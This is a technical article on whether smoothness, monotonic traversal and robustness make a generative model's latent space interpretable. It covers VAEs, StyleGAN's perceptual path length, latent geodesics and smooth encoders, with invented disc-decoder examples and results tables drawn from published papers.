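# Smoothness and monotonic traversal as criteria for an interpretable latent space

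## Latent spaces, generative factors and traversals

A generative model produces new images, melodies, speech or text resembling its training examples. Many such models start from a short list of internal numbers, called the latent vector, and turn it into an output. The set of all possible latent vectors is the model's latent space. Ordinary training does not require any of these numbers to have a meaning that a person could recognize. Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, describe the latent space of a common type of image generator as a black box because users don't know how it relates to properties such as age and gender, or which directions would change them.

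A common way to test whether a latent space is interpretable is to move a latent vector along one direction and watch the output. Researchers tend to call the space interpretable when the output changes gradually (smoothness), small disturbances leave it nearly unchanged (robustness), and one property steadily increases or decreases (monotonic traversal). *Smooth InfoMax* (Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas, 2024), a paper on speech models, gives the usual reasoning that a network is easier to analyse if small latent changes have small effects, while abrupt changes and gaps make analysis harder. This seems right, but how far it holds depends on how these models work.

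### Encoders, decoders and holes

The simplest model with a latent space is the autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder E compresses an input x into a latent vector z, called its code. The decoder D turns z back into data of the same kind as x. Training adjusts both networks until the squared difference between x and D(E(x)) is small across the training examples. Since z usually holds far fewer numbers than x, the networks cannot just copy the input and must learn a compact description of it.

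In *Processsing Simple Geometric Attributes with Autoencoders*, Newson, Gousseau and colleagues (2019) generated 3,000 grey images of centred discs, each image 64 by 64 pixels, and trained an autoencoder whose latent vector was a single number. That number was enough for the network to redraw the discs correctly, and values between the codes of a small and a large disc gave discs of intermediate size. The researchers then trained a new network without any discs of radius between 11 and 18 pixels, out of a maximum possible radius of 32. It failed on the missing sizes, although it had seen both smaller and larger discs.

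A hole is a region of latent space that training did not cover and where the decoder's output is unpredictable or invalid. Missing data can cause holes, but a plain autoencoder can have them even when no data are missing. As the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the encoder maps each example to a single point, and nothing prevents these points from forming isolated clusters with large empty regions between them. Moving a latent vector from one cluster to the next will therefore produce nonsense outputs along the way.

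### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaced the single point with a small cloud. Their variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that computes, for every input and every latent dimension, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The code is then a random draw:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

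The symbol ⊙ means multiplication dimension by dimension, and ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension. The same picture therefore gets a slightly different code each time, and the decoder has to reproduce the picture from each one.

For each training example x, training maximises the following quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

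Here q(z|x) is the cloud of codes for x, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to x given z. The first part is the reconstruction term, which is high when codes from the cloud lead back to the original input. The second part contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the cloud is from a standard normal distribution. This is the model's prior, the distribution assumed for codes before any input is observed. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the prior. In Kingma and Welling's VAE, β is 1.

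With normal distributions the KL term has an exact formula, a sum over the latent dimensions j:

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

In one dimension, a cloud with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has a penalty of zero. A cloud with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of about 3.81, of which 2.00 comes from its distance from the origin and 1.81 from its narrowness. The term pulls codes towards the centre and keeps the clouds wide. If every cloud matched the prior exactly, the penalty would be zero, but all inputs would have the same code and the decoder could not tell them apart. The reconstruction term prevents that, at least when β is moderate.

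Denoodt and colleagues conjecture that this helps with holes because each input now covers a region, and the decoder has to give similar outputs throughout it. The KL term packs these regions around the origin, which leaves less room for gaps. Their argument concerns gaps between the codes of examples the model has seen. It offers less for sizes or shapes missing from the data altogether. Newson and colleagues considered a prior of this kind for their missing discs but dismissed it because it does not by itself encourage correct interpolation. The survey *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) notes that a VAE becomes an ordinary autoencoder again if the noise is reduced to zero and the prior term is left out.

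Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, made β adjustable and set it above 1, for instance to 4 for simple shapes and 250 for photographs of celebrities' faces. They wanted each latent dimension to take charge of one recognisable property. Often it did, but the pictures tended to become blurrier. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain the trade-off by splitting the KL term, averaged over the data, into two quantities:

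$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first, I(x;z), is how much information the code carries about the input. The second is the distance between the pooled codes of the data set, q(z), and the prior, p(z). Keeping the second low encourages the latent dimensions to vary independently, as Higgins and colleagues intended. But a larger β penalises both more heavily, so the code also loses information that the decoder needs for fine detail. If β is too high, the code also becomes worse at separating properties.

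*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN's decoder, called the generator, turns a random latent vector into an output. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these outputs from real examples, while the generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. A basic GAN has no encoder, so exploration of its latent space usually starts from a random vector rather than a chosen photograph.

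A language model's activations can also serve as a latent space. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats them this way, with the later layers as the decoder that turns them into probabilities for the next piece of text.

### Generative factors, attributes and disentanglement

A generative factor is a property that varies across the data and helps to determine each example. In artificial data, the factors are known exactly. For example, Higgins and colleagues drew every combination of three shapes, 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 angles, which makes 737,280 pictures. In real data, the factors are rarely all known. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) work with galaxies in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*. Astronomers can calculate some of a galaxy's factors, such as stellar mass and distance, but others remain unmeasured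 or unsuspected.

An attribute is a number that one measures on an output to track a factor. For a disc, one could count the dark pixels and work out the radius from the area. The choice of attribute can affect whether a traversal appears even. Newson and colleagues found that their one-number code followed the area of the disc, not its radius. If a decoder increases the area in six equal steps, from an empty picture to a disc of radius 6, the radii are 0, 2.4, 3.5, 4.2, 4.9, 5.5 and 6. The same pictures are therefore evenly spaced in area but unevenly spaced in radius.

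In a disentangled latent space, each dimension controls one generative factor without affecting the others. For faces, one dimension might turn the head without changing the smile. Kim and Mnih use this definition but call it simplistic, since it doesn't allow for factors that are correlated or hierarchical. It also fits rotation poorly. In the β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained on shapes, two latent dimensions together encoded the rotation angle, apparently as its sine and cosine. This is a sensible way to represent an angle, which repeats after a full turn, but it breaks the rule of one dimension per factor.

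A model can get a high disentanglement score without capturing every factor. Higgins and colleagues generated pairs of pictures that agreed in one factor and differed at random in the rest, and used a simple classifier to identify the shared factor from the average difference between the codes. The classifier was right 99.2% of the time for their β-VAE and 61.6% for an ordinary VAE. Yet Kim and Mnih produced a β-VAE that did not encode orientation and still scored 100%, because the classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination. Ganguli and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Locatello and co-workers that training without labels cannot be relied on to disentangle factors unless the model or the data already favour the right solution. The method of Ganguli and colleagues organises part of the latent space using whatever factors are known and leaves the rest entangled.

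### A traversal, step by step

A traversal is a series of outputs that come from moving a latent vector step by step along a direction or path. The usual procedure is short:

1. Encode an example, or draw a random latent vector, to get a starting point.
2. Choose a direction, often a single latent dimension, and a range.
3. Move along the direction in equal steps and keep everything else fixed.
4. Decode the latent vector at each step.
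5. Measure the attribute on each output.

The vector at each step is z + αd, where d is the direction and α sets how far to move. Higgins and colleagues varied one dimension at a time from −3 to 3, three standard deviations either side of the prior's mean, and held the other dimensions at the values the encoder computed for a chosen picture. About 99.7% of a standard normal distribution lies in that range, and a VAE's decoder gets little training on values outside it.

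In what follows, "equal steps" means equal distances in the latent space. Kingma and Welling instead published grids of digits and faces from a two-dimensional latent space with points evenly spaced in probability, which places them closer together near the centre, where codes are common. With seven points from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the outermost step covers 0.80 latent units and the one next to the centre covers 0.39. A decoder that responds evenly across the latent space would therefore look jumpy at the edges of such a grid.

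A traversal can also run between two examples. Goodfellow and colleagues decoded points on a straight line between latent vectors and showed handwritten digits changing from one into another. Zhang (2026), in *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, does the same between pairs of sentences. Text can't change as gradually as an image, so neighbouring points can decode to identical sentences, and Zhang lists only the unique outputs.

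Many papers stop at the fourth step and let readers judge the pictures. Kim and Mnih consider this useful for noticing that a model has failed to disentangle its factors, but unsuitable for comparing methods reliably. Someone would have to inspect many traversals, over several starting images, training runs and stages of training, and the verdict would still be subjective. When the true factors are unknown, however, they see no other workable option. Measuring an attribute removes some of the subjectivity, but someone must first choose which attribute to measure.

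### Four decoders that draw a disc

Suppose that a decoder draws a disc and that one latent dimension affects its radius. A traversal visits seven equally spaced points, from −3 to 3, and someone measures the radius at each. Here are the results for four invented decoders, with 0 standing for an empty picture:

| Latent value | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
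| Gentle curve | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rise and fall | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The four decoders differ in how easily a person could learn to use them. Suppose someone uses a slider to set the latent value and wants a disc of radius 4. With the even decoder, the right setting is 1, and anyone could predict it after two or three tries. With the gentle curve, the right setting is between 1 and 2, and a person who overshoots knows which way to go back. The step decoder doesn't produce a disc of radius 4 at any of the seven points. The rise-and-fall decoder produces one at both −1 and 1, but the rule "push right for a bigger disc" works only on the left half of the slider.

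The first two decoders look easy and the others look worse. Still, the step decoder is probably the simplest to describe, since it is off on the left and on from the middle. A person could learn that in seconds and predict all seven pictures correctly, but still couldn't use it to draw a medium-sized disc. The rise-and-fall decoder is not hard to learn either, once someone has pointed out the turn in the middle. "Interpretable" can mean either that a person can predict the output or that they can obtain the output they want.

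Smoothness means that small moves in the latent space cause small changes in the output, without sudden changes of rate. The step decoder fails here because all of its change in size happens between −1 and 0. Monotonic traversal means that the attribute only rises or only falls along the traversal. The rise-and-fall decoder fails this criterion, although its radius never changes by more than 2 from one point to the next. Robustness means that the code or the output stays nearly the same under disturbances that should not matter, such as a little noise in the encoder's input picture. The table doesn't measure robustness, since each row records a single undisturbed run. The even decoder might still belong to a model whose encoder gives a disc a very different code after a few pixels have changed.

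## What smoothness means

The definition of smoothness used so far covers several mathematical properties, and a decoder can have some without the others. Papers on latent spaces often use "smooth" for all of them, so a reader can know that a space is smooth and still not know much about how a traversal will look.

### From continuity to straightness

The weakest of these properties is continuity. A decoder D is continuous at a latent vector z if staying close enough to z keeps the output as close to D(z) as anyone cares to ask. Neural networks for images consist almost entirely of continuous operations, so practically all of them pass. But continuity permits changes that look like jumps. This formula, for example, gives the same seven radii as the step decoder:

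$$r(z) = \frac{6}{1 + e^{-100(z + 0.5)}}$$

The function has derivatives of every order, so it is smooth in the pure-mathematics sense. But the radius rises from 10% to 90% of its final value within 0.044 latent units, less than a twentieth of one traversal step.

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on steepness. It is the smallest L for which

$$\|D(z) - D(z')\| \le L\,\|z - z'\|$$

holds for every pair of latent vectors. If the output is the radius, L is 1 for the even decoder and 150 for the formula above. Since 150 is still finite, "the decoder has a bounded Lipschitz constant" says very little unless the number comes with it. (Limits on L also serve as a defence against disturbed inputs, which is a matter of robustness.)

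The constant limits the rate of change, but the rate can still vary within that limit. The rise-and-fall decoder's slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, but it flips from +2 to −2 in the middle. A slowly changing slope is therefore a separate requirement. The gentle curve meets it because its steps grow from 0.5 to 1.5 in increments of 0.2.

Even speed means that equal latent steps change the output by equal amounts. The gentle curve doesn't meet this criterion, because its last step changes the output three times as much as its first. The rise-and-fall decoder does, because speed doesn't depend on direction. Straightness, which does depend on direction, means that the output moves in one direction throughout, so the distance it travels equals the distance between its two ends.

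| Decoder | Largest step | Largest difference between neighbouring steps | Standard deviation of step size | Distance travelled | Distance between ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gentle curve | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 6 | 6 |
| Step | 6 | 6 | 2.24 | 6 | 6 |
| Rise and fall | 2 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

When the output is a single number, such as a radius, a path is straight if it never turns back. For whole pictures, a straight path is not always desirable. The straight path between two pictures in pixel space is a cross-fade, in which one disc fades out while the other fades in. If the disc is supposed to move across the picture, most viewers would rather see it slide, and a sliding disc follows a strongly curved path through pixel space.

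### The decoder's Jacobian

The tool for measuring all this at a single point is the Jacobian J(z), a matrix with one row for each number in the output and one column for each latent dimension. Each entry gives the rate at which one output number changes as one latent dimension changes. For a small latent step δ, the output changes by about Jδ, so

$$\|D(z+\delta) - D(z)\|^2 \approx \delta^\top J^\top J\, \delta$$

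JᵀJ has only as many rows and columns as there are latent dimensions, even if the picture has a million pixels. Its diagonal holds the squared rate of change for each dimension, and its other entries show how much two dimensions change the output in the same way. It is called the pullback metric because it carries a distance between outputs back into the latent space, and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard name.

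Suppose that the even disc decoder has a second latent dimension, which moves the disc sideways by 10 pixels per unit. If radius and position describe the output, then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

A latent step of 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 along the first dimension and by 1 along the second. Both traversals are perfectly even, but the second is ten times as steep, and the Lipschitz constant of the whole decoder is 10.

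### Latent scale and output distance

Relabeling the second axis to run from −30 to 30 instead of −3 to 3 does not change the pictures the decoder produces, but the 10 in the Jacobian becomes a 1, and the Lipschitz constant drops from 10 to 1. Stretching the axis of the steep formula by a factor of 150 likewise reduces its greatest slope to 1. A measure of steepness is therefore meaningful only if the latent scale is fixed. In a VAE, the prior roughly fixes this scale, since codes have to fit a distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

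Uneven relabelling can also make equal movements of the slider give equal changes in radius. For the gentle curve, this means labelling the slider with the radius it produces. The steep formula becomes even too, once the narrow stretch where the disc grows is spread over the whole slider. The same method works for any continuous decoder with one latent dimension and a steadily rising radius, so even speed depends on the labels as much as on the decoder. Relabelling can cause a problem, though, in a model that draws its latent vectors at random. Under a standard normal prior, only about 1.5% of draws land in the 0.044-wide stretch, so the step decoder hardly ever draws a medium-sized disc. After relabelling, medium-sized discs would be common, which is wrong if they are rare in the data.

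The choice of output distance matters just as much. Equal steps in radius change the area by unequal amounts, so if distance is the number of changed pixels, the even decoder's last step is eleven times as large as its first.

The usual Euclidean pixel distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, gives a stranger result. Imagine a black disc with perfectly sharp edges and infinitely fine pixels. When its radius grows from r to r + δ, the pixels that change form a ring, and the distance is the square root of the ring's area:

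$$\sqrt{\pi(2r\delta + \delta^2)}$$

At a radius of 3, growth of 0.01 gives a distance of 0.43, and growth of 0.0001 gives 0.043. The step is a hundred times smaller but the distance is only ten times smaller, so the ratio of distance to step rises without limit as the steps shrink. Under this distance, the decoder is continuous but has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the area of the ring is used as the distance instead, the ratio settles near 19. Real pictures have softer edges and a limited number of pixels, so the ratio eventually levels off, but the same decoder can still look smooth under one distance and steep under another. The general form of the pullback metric, JᵀGJ, allows for this by using the matrix G to represent the chosen output distance.

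### Why a noisy encoder favours smoothness

If a VAE's decoder is roughly linear across the cloud of noisy codes for one input x, its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(\mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon) - x\|^2 \approx \|D(\mu) - x\|^2 + \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \|J_j\|^2$$

where J_j is column j of the Jacobian. The sum at the end is the cost of the noise, and a flatter decoder pays less of it. Training could also lower the cost by shrinking the noise, or by moving the codes far apart so that a flat decoder can still tell them apart, which is the relabelling trick again. The KL term penalises both. Moving a code from μ = 2 to μ = 20, for instance, raises that part of its penalty from 2 to 200. So the noise creates the pressure towards smoothness, and the prior closes the easy ways out.

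Denoodt and colleagues make this argument in words and extend it to Smooth InfoMax, which trains without a decoder. Smooth InfoMax builds on Greedy InfoMax, which cuts speech into short patches and trains an encoder to distinguish the patches that follow a given one from random patches, using a similarity score between two codes. Greedy InfoMax gives each patch a fixed code, and Smooth InfoMax adds noise and a KL term at several depths of the network. Two nearby codes should then have nearly equal similarity to any third code, and a decoder trained afterwards should turn them into similar sounds.

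The researchers present this as a conjecture, which seems right because the formula above limits the average change inside one cloud. It doesn't limit how fast the output may change between clouds, where two very different inputs can be neighbours. As evidence, they decoded a series of points between the codes for "bidi" and "baga" and saw no abrupt changes or nonsensical outputs in the sound waves. They give no numerical smoothness score for either method.

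They do report what the change cost. A simple classifier had to recognise properties of the speech from the codes, first on 851 short recordings of made-up words such as "gi-ga-bu" and then on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings:

| Task | Number of classes | Greedy InfoMax | Smooth InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel (made-up words) | 3 | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| Syllable (made-up words) | 9 | 50.0% | 44.5% |
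| Speaker (LibriSpeech) | 251 | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Speech sound (LibriSpeech) | 41 | 61.8% | 60.2% |

The largest loss is in syllables, which depend on consonants, and a decoder trained on the smooth codes often got consonants wrong. A network trained with labels reached 83.3% on syllables. Most of the shortfall from that figure was already present in Greedy InfoMax, so it doesn't show that smoothing wiped out the short, sudden sounds.

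In return, Smooth InfoMax packed the information into fewer dimensions than Greedy InfoMax. In its third module, replacing the values of the 64 most important of 512 dimensions with those from another recording left 28% of the difference between the two decoded sounds, compared with 81% for Greedy InfoMax. This concentration should make the codes easier to inspect, but the test doesn't measure how smoothly the information varies.

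### Perceptual path length

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced the best-known score of smoothness, along with StyleGAN, a GAN with two latent spaces. The first space, Z, contains vectors of 512 numbers sampled from a fixed distribution. A mapping network f turns each of these into a vector in the second space, W, and a synthesis network g generates an image from that vector.

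The model has two spaces because the training data rarely contain every combination of factors. If the photographs include no men with long hair, no part of Z should produce one, because random draws would then produce faces unlike the training data. The mapping from Z to the factors has to bend around the missing combination, so a straight line through Z no longer changes one factor at a time. W does not have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo some of the bending.

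Karras and colleagues needed a way to check this, and the existing disentanglement scores required an encoder, which their GAN didn't have. They turned to interpolation. Features that are absent from both end images sometimes appear halfway between them, and they took such drastic changes as a sign that the space is entangled. Their score for Z is

$$l_Z = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t)),\; G(\mathrm{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t+\epsilon))\big)\right]$$

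Here G is the whole generator, z₁ and z₂ are random latent vectors, t is a random position between them, and ε is 0.0001. Slerp interpolates along an arc, which suits Z because its vectors are normalised to a fixed length. In W, the formula uses straight lines. The distance d compares the two images through the internal features of an image classifier, weighted to agree with human judgements of similarity. The score is an average over 100,000 samples.

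Because d behaves like a squared distance, dividing by ε² gives the squared speed at which the image changes. Despite its name, perceptual path length is therefore an average of squared speeds. Squaring gives an uneven path a higher average than an even one with the same total change. If a disc grows from radius 0 to 6 at an even speed over a path of length 1, the average is 6² = 36. If all the growth happens in one sixth of the path, the speed there is 36, and the average is 36²/6 = 216.

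These are some of the results for faces, where lower is better. The last column is separability, a second score from the same paper. It measures how well a flat boundary in the latent space divides faces with an attribute from those without it, over 40 attributes.

| Generator | Space | Path length, whole path | Path length, ends only | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
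| Traditional with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
| Traditional with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN without noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 376.6 | 3.61 |
| StyleGAN with noise inputs | W | 200.5 | 160.6 | 3.54 |
| StyleGAN, final version | W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

The main comparison is between 412.0 for the traditional generator and 234.0 for the final StyleGAN. The second and third rows are more informative because they describe the same generator. At the ends of the paths, the images are identical in both spaces, yet the score is 902.0 in Z and 212.2 in W. This is the same effect as in the relabelled slider example, but in 512 dimensions. The whole-path score for W is higher than the score for its ends because straight lines in W can cross regions that the mapping network never reaches, where the synthesis network produces poor images.

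StyleGAN's noise inputs supply fresh random numbers for details such as the exact position of each hair, so the latent vector need not determine them. Adding these inputs cut the path length from 446.2 to 200.5, the largest single improvement, but left separability almost unchanged. The improvement therefore had little to do with separating one factor from another. Before the change, fine detail had probably been shifting at every latent step and adding to the path length.

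### What a low score can hide

A decoder that always draws the same picture has a perceptual path length of zero, the best possible score. A blurry decoder also scores well because it has little detail to change. In the disc example, suppose a decoder changes the radius by only 2 in total, and does so abruptly, within one sixth of the path. It scores 12²/6 = 24 and so ranks ahead of the even decoder, which covers the full range of sizes but scores 36.

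The score also measures how much the image changes without regard to what changes. If a latent dimension makes a disc grow and drift sideways together at a steady rate, the score does not penalize it. The score does not penalize a change of direction either, so a disc with radii 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 scores exactly as well as one that grows from 0 to 6. In the StyleGAN results, smoothness and separation moved in opposite directions. When Karras and colleagues deepened the mapping network from two layers to eight, separability improved from 6.25 to 3.79, but path length worsened from 217.8 to 234.0.

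Perceptual path length may also reflect image quality. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, lists it among the more popular measures and describes it as a test of whether the factors of variation are properly separated. The survey also shows that StyleGAN images with low individual scores tend to look better than those with high ones. A low average could therefore come from an orderly latent space or just from fewer malformed pictures. However, the relation doesn't always hold, since path length slowly rose during StyleGAN's training while image quality kept improving.

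Despite these limits, the score can still be useful for comparing two spaces of the same generator, where the pictures are largely the same. Between different generators, a lower score is weak evidence of an easier latent space unless image quality and the range of outputs are also similar. Checking whether one chosen property changes as intended requires a score based on a measured attribute.

### Unevenness along a path

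In *Few-shot Image Generation with Mixup-based Distance Learning*, Kong, Kim and colleagues (2021) wanted to detect what they call a "stairlike" latent space. A GAN trained on only ten pictures tends to memorise them, so when one interpolates between two latent vectors, the output stays close to one memorised picture for a while and then suddenly switches to another.

An average can miss this pattern, so the MixDL paper divided each of 5,000 paths into ten equal parts, measured the perceptual change over each part, and reported the standard deviation as well as the mean. On five pictures of the cartoon character Totoro, the generator FastGAN had a lower mean than MixDL (10.03 against 11.75) but nearly twice the standard deviation (12.14 against 6.44). FastGAN looks smoother by the mean, but its changes come in bursts. The perceptual distance between the two ends of a path was about the same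 for both, so MixDL's lower standard deviation wasn't due to a smaller overall change.

The standard deviation should be compared with the mean, because both are small for a decoder whose output changes little. For Totoro, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 1.21 for FastGAN and 0.55 for MixDL. Uniformly stretching the latent space doesn't affect this measure, since every path is divided into ten parts regardless of its length. But with only ten parts, the result is the same whether the whole change takes up a full part or just a thousandth of the path within it.

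### Smoothness for the benefit of another network

Recent image generators have brought a different reason to want smoothness. In a latent diffusion model, an autoencoder first compresses images into latent vectors, and a second network learns to produce new latent vectors by removing noise step by step. Yue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?*, asked which properties of the latent space make the second network's job easier. One of their measures is local perceptual continuity:

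$$\mathrm{LPC}_\epsilon = \mathbb{E}_{x,u}\left[\frac{d\big(D(z+\epsilon u), D(z)\big) + d\big(D(z-\epsilon u), D(z)\big)}{2}\right]$$

The vector z is the code of a real image x, u is a random direction, and d is a perceptual distance of the same family as StyleGAN's. A lower score means a more continuous space. This score measures perceptual change in all directions around the codes of real images, whereas perceptual path length measures it along paths between random vectors.

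Yue and colleagues set the step ε to 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 times the length of z and give small steps more weight. Because the step is proportional to the length of z, stretching the whole latent space doesn't change the score, though stretching a single axis can. The largest step is twice as long as z, so it is not very local, but it carries only about 4% of the weight.

They then added a training term that penalises perceptual differences between images decoded from neighbouring latent vectors. Continuity improved from 0.320 to 0.221, and the quality of generated images, measured by the distance between their statistics and those of real images, improved from 7.18 to 2.53 (lower is better for both measures). Two other training terms, one for spatial layout and one for grouping images by meaning, improved quality almost as much, to 2.74 and 2.63, but barely changed continuity, which was 0.296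 and 0.286. All three terms together gave the best results, 0.170 for continuity and 1.86 for quality. Of the measures they tried across a range of existing autoencoders, continuity was the most clearly related to image quality. Smoothness apparently helps the second network, but the network can get much of the same benefit without it.

Yue and colleagues warn that a decoder too insensitive to its input can also get a good continuity score. Their own tests show a milder version of this problem. Training with large disturbances instead of small ones improved continuity from 0.219 to 0.205 but made both reconstructions and generated images slightly worse. The study also had no human participants, so it leaves open whether people can easily navigate a space in which a diffusion model learns quickly.

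### Geodesics

One can also leave the latent space as it is and choose a better path through it. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points, and in this setting its length is the total change in the image along the way. Zaher and colleagues look for the path γ, running from t = 0 to t = 1, with the lowest energy:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \gamma'(t)^\top J^\top G J\, \gamma'(t)\, dt$$

The integrand is the squared speed that perceptual path length averages, but with a different output distance. For a path of length L, the energy is at least L²/2 and reaches that minimum only if the speed is constant. Minimising the energy therefore gives a short path with constant speed. In practice, the method places about ten points between two images and adjusts them together.

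The result depends heavily on G. Zaher and colleagues compared four ways of interpolating with StyleGAN2, a successor of StyleGAN:

- Straight lines in the latent space produced warped textures and animals of no clear species.
- Paths that minimised pixel differences blended unrelated features, much like a cross-fade.
- Distances based on the features of an ordinary image classifier gave better transitions, but some fading and sudden changes remained.
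- Distances based on a classifier trained to withstand deliberate disturbances gave gradual transitions in which the animals and faces stayed coherent.

The proposed explanation is that tiny, meaningless changes to an image can greatly shift an ordinary classifier's features, so distances based on those features are a poor guide to what people see. This seems plausible, though the comparison was made by looking at example pictures.

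They also measured the average perceptual change between successive images, which was markedly smaller along their geodesics than along straight lines or arcs between the same two images. Because the endpoints and the number of steps were the same, this mostly shows that the geodesics are shorter. Showing that they are also more even would require a measure of spread like that of Kong and colleagues.

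Computing a geodesic on a single graphics processor takes 3.4 minutes for a path of ten points and 7.2 minutes for twenty. Geodesics also usually curve through the latent space, so following one means changing many latent numbers at once, in proportions that shift along the way. The pictures may change gradually and evenly, but no single dimension or direction works as a slider that a person could learn to use.

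## What robustness means

Smoothness concerns deliberate moves through the latent space. Robustness concerns moves that nobody intended, such as a speck of dust on a photograph or a small error in a code. Researchers use the word for three different claims:

- Encoder robustness: the code barely moves when the input changes slightly.
- Decoder robustness: the output barely moves when the code changes slightly.
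- Interventional robustness: the latent dimension that tracks one generative factor stays put when other factors change.

Any one of these three can hold without the other two. Suppose pictures of discs vary in radius r and horizontal position p, both from 0 to 6, and some pictures have a stray dark pixel in the corner (s = 1 if it is there, 0 if not). Three invented encoders each turn a picture into two numbers. Each encoder has a decoder that recovers r and p exactly from the code of any picture without the stray pixel.

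| What holds | First number | Second number | Shift in first number from the stray pixel | Change in drawn radius after a nudge of 0.02 to the first number | Shift in first number when the disc crosses the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder robustness only | 0.01(r + p) | 0.01(r − p) | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| Decoder robustness only | r + p + 6s | r − p | 50% | 0.01 | 50% |
| Interventional robustness only | 0.01(r + 3s) | 0.01p | 50% | 2 | 0% |

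The percentages are shares of the range that the first number covers on clean pictures. The nudge has a fixed size because errors in a code usually come from outside the encoder, such as from a second network that generates the codes, and do not shrink when the encoder packs its codes closer together.

### Encoder robustness

An encoder can fail badly even if its VAE redraws ordinary pictures well. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes an attack that searches for a small distortion that, when added to a picture, gives it nearly the same code as an unrelated target picture. The decoder then draws the target.

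Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, found that the VAE's training objective is one cause of poor robustness. The objective is a sum over the training data, so an input that never occurs there can have any code without affecting the total. A slightly altered photograph is almost always absent from the training data.

They demonstrated the problem on a miniature VAE whose encoder is a table with a separate row for each possible input. After training, the rows for inputs absent from the training data depended entirely on their random starting values, yet the decoder was smooth and the model fitted the data fairly well. A real encoder uses the same weights for every picture, so what it learns from one should partly carry over to similar ones. I therefore expect the failure to be less complete in practice, but the training objective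 does nothing to prevent it.

A traversal uses the encoder at most once, to find its starting point, and the rest of the traversal tests only the decoder. Cemgil and colleagues therefore warn against judging a representation by its traversals or by the quality of its samples.

Their remedy, the smooth encoder, adds three steps to ordinary VAE training:

1. Take a training picture x and compute its cloud of codes.
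2. Search among pictures within a small distance of x for the one whose cloud lies farthest from that of x.
3. Penalise the distance between the two clouds.

Only the real picture enters the reconstruction term, so the decoder's objective stays the same. The distance is a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to carry probability to turn one cloud into the other. For a VAE's clouds, its basic form is

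$$W^2 = \sum_j \left[(\mu_j - \mu'_j)^2 + (\sigma_j - \sigma'_j)^2\right]$$

To test the result, the researchers trained encoders on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and froze them. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise 17 attributes from the codes, and attacked each test picture with a search for a small disturbance that would change the classifier's answer. These are five of the 17 results, with accuracy in per cent:

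| Attribute | VAE | VAE under attack | Smooth encoder | Smooth encoder under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.8 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 86.5 |
| Wearing a hat | 96.6 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 77.3 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 33.0 |
| Smiling | 82.7 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 1.1 |
| Lipstick | 79.2 | 0.0 | 80.3 | 0.6 |

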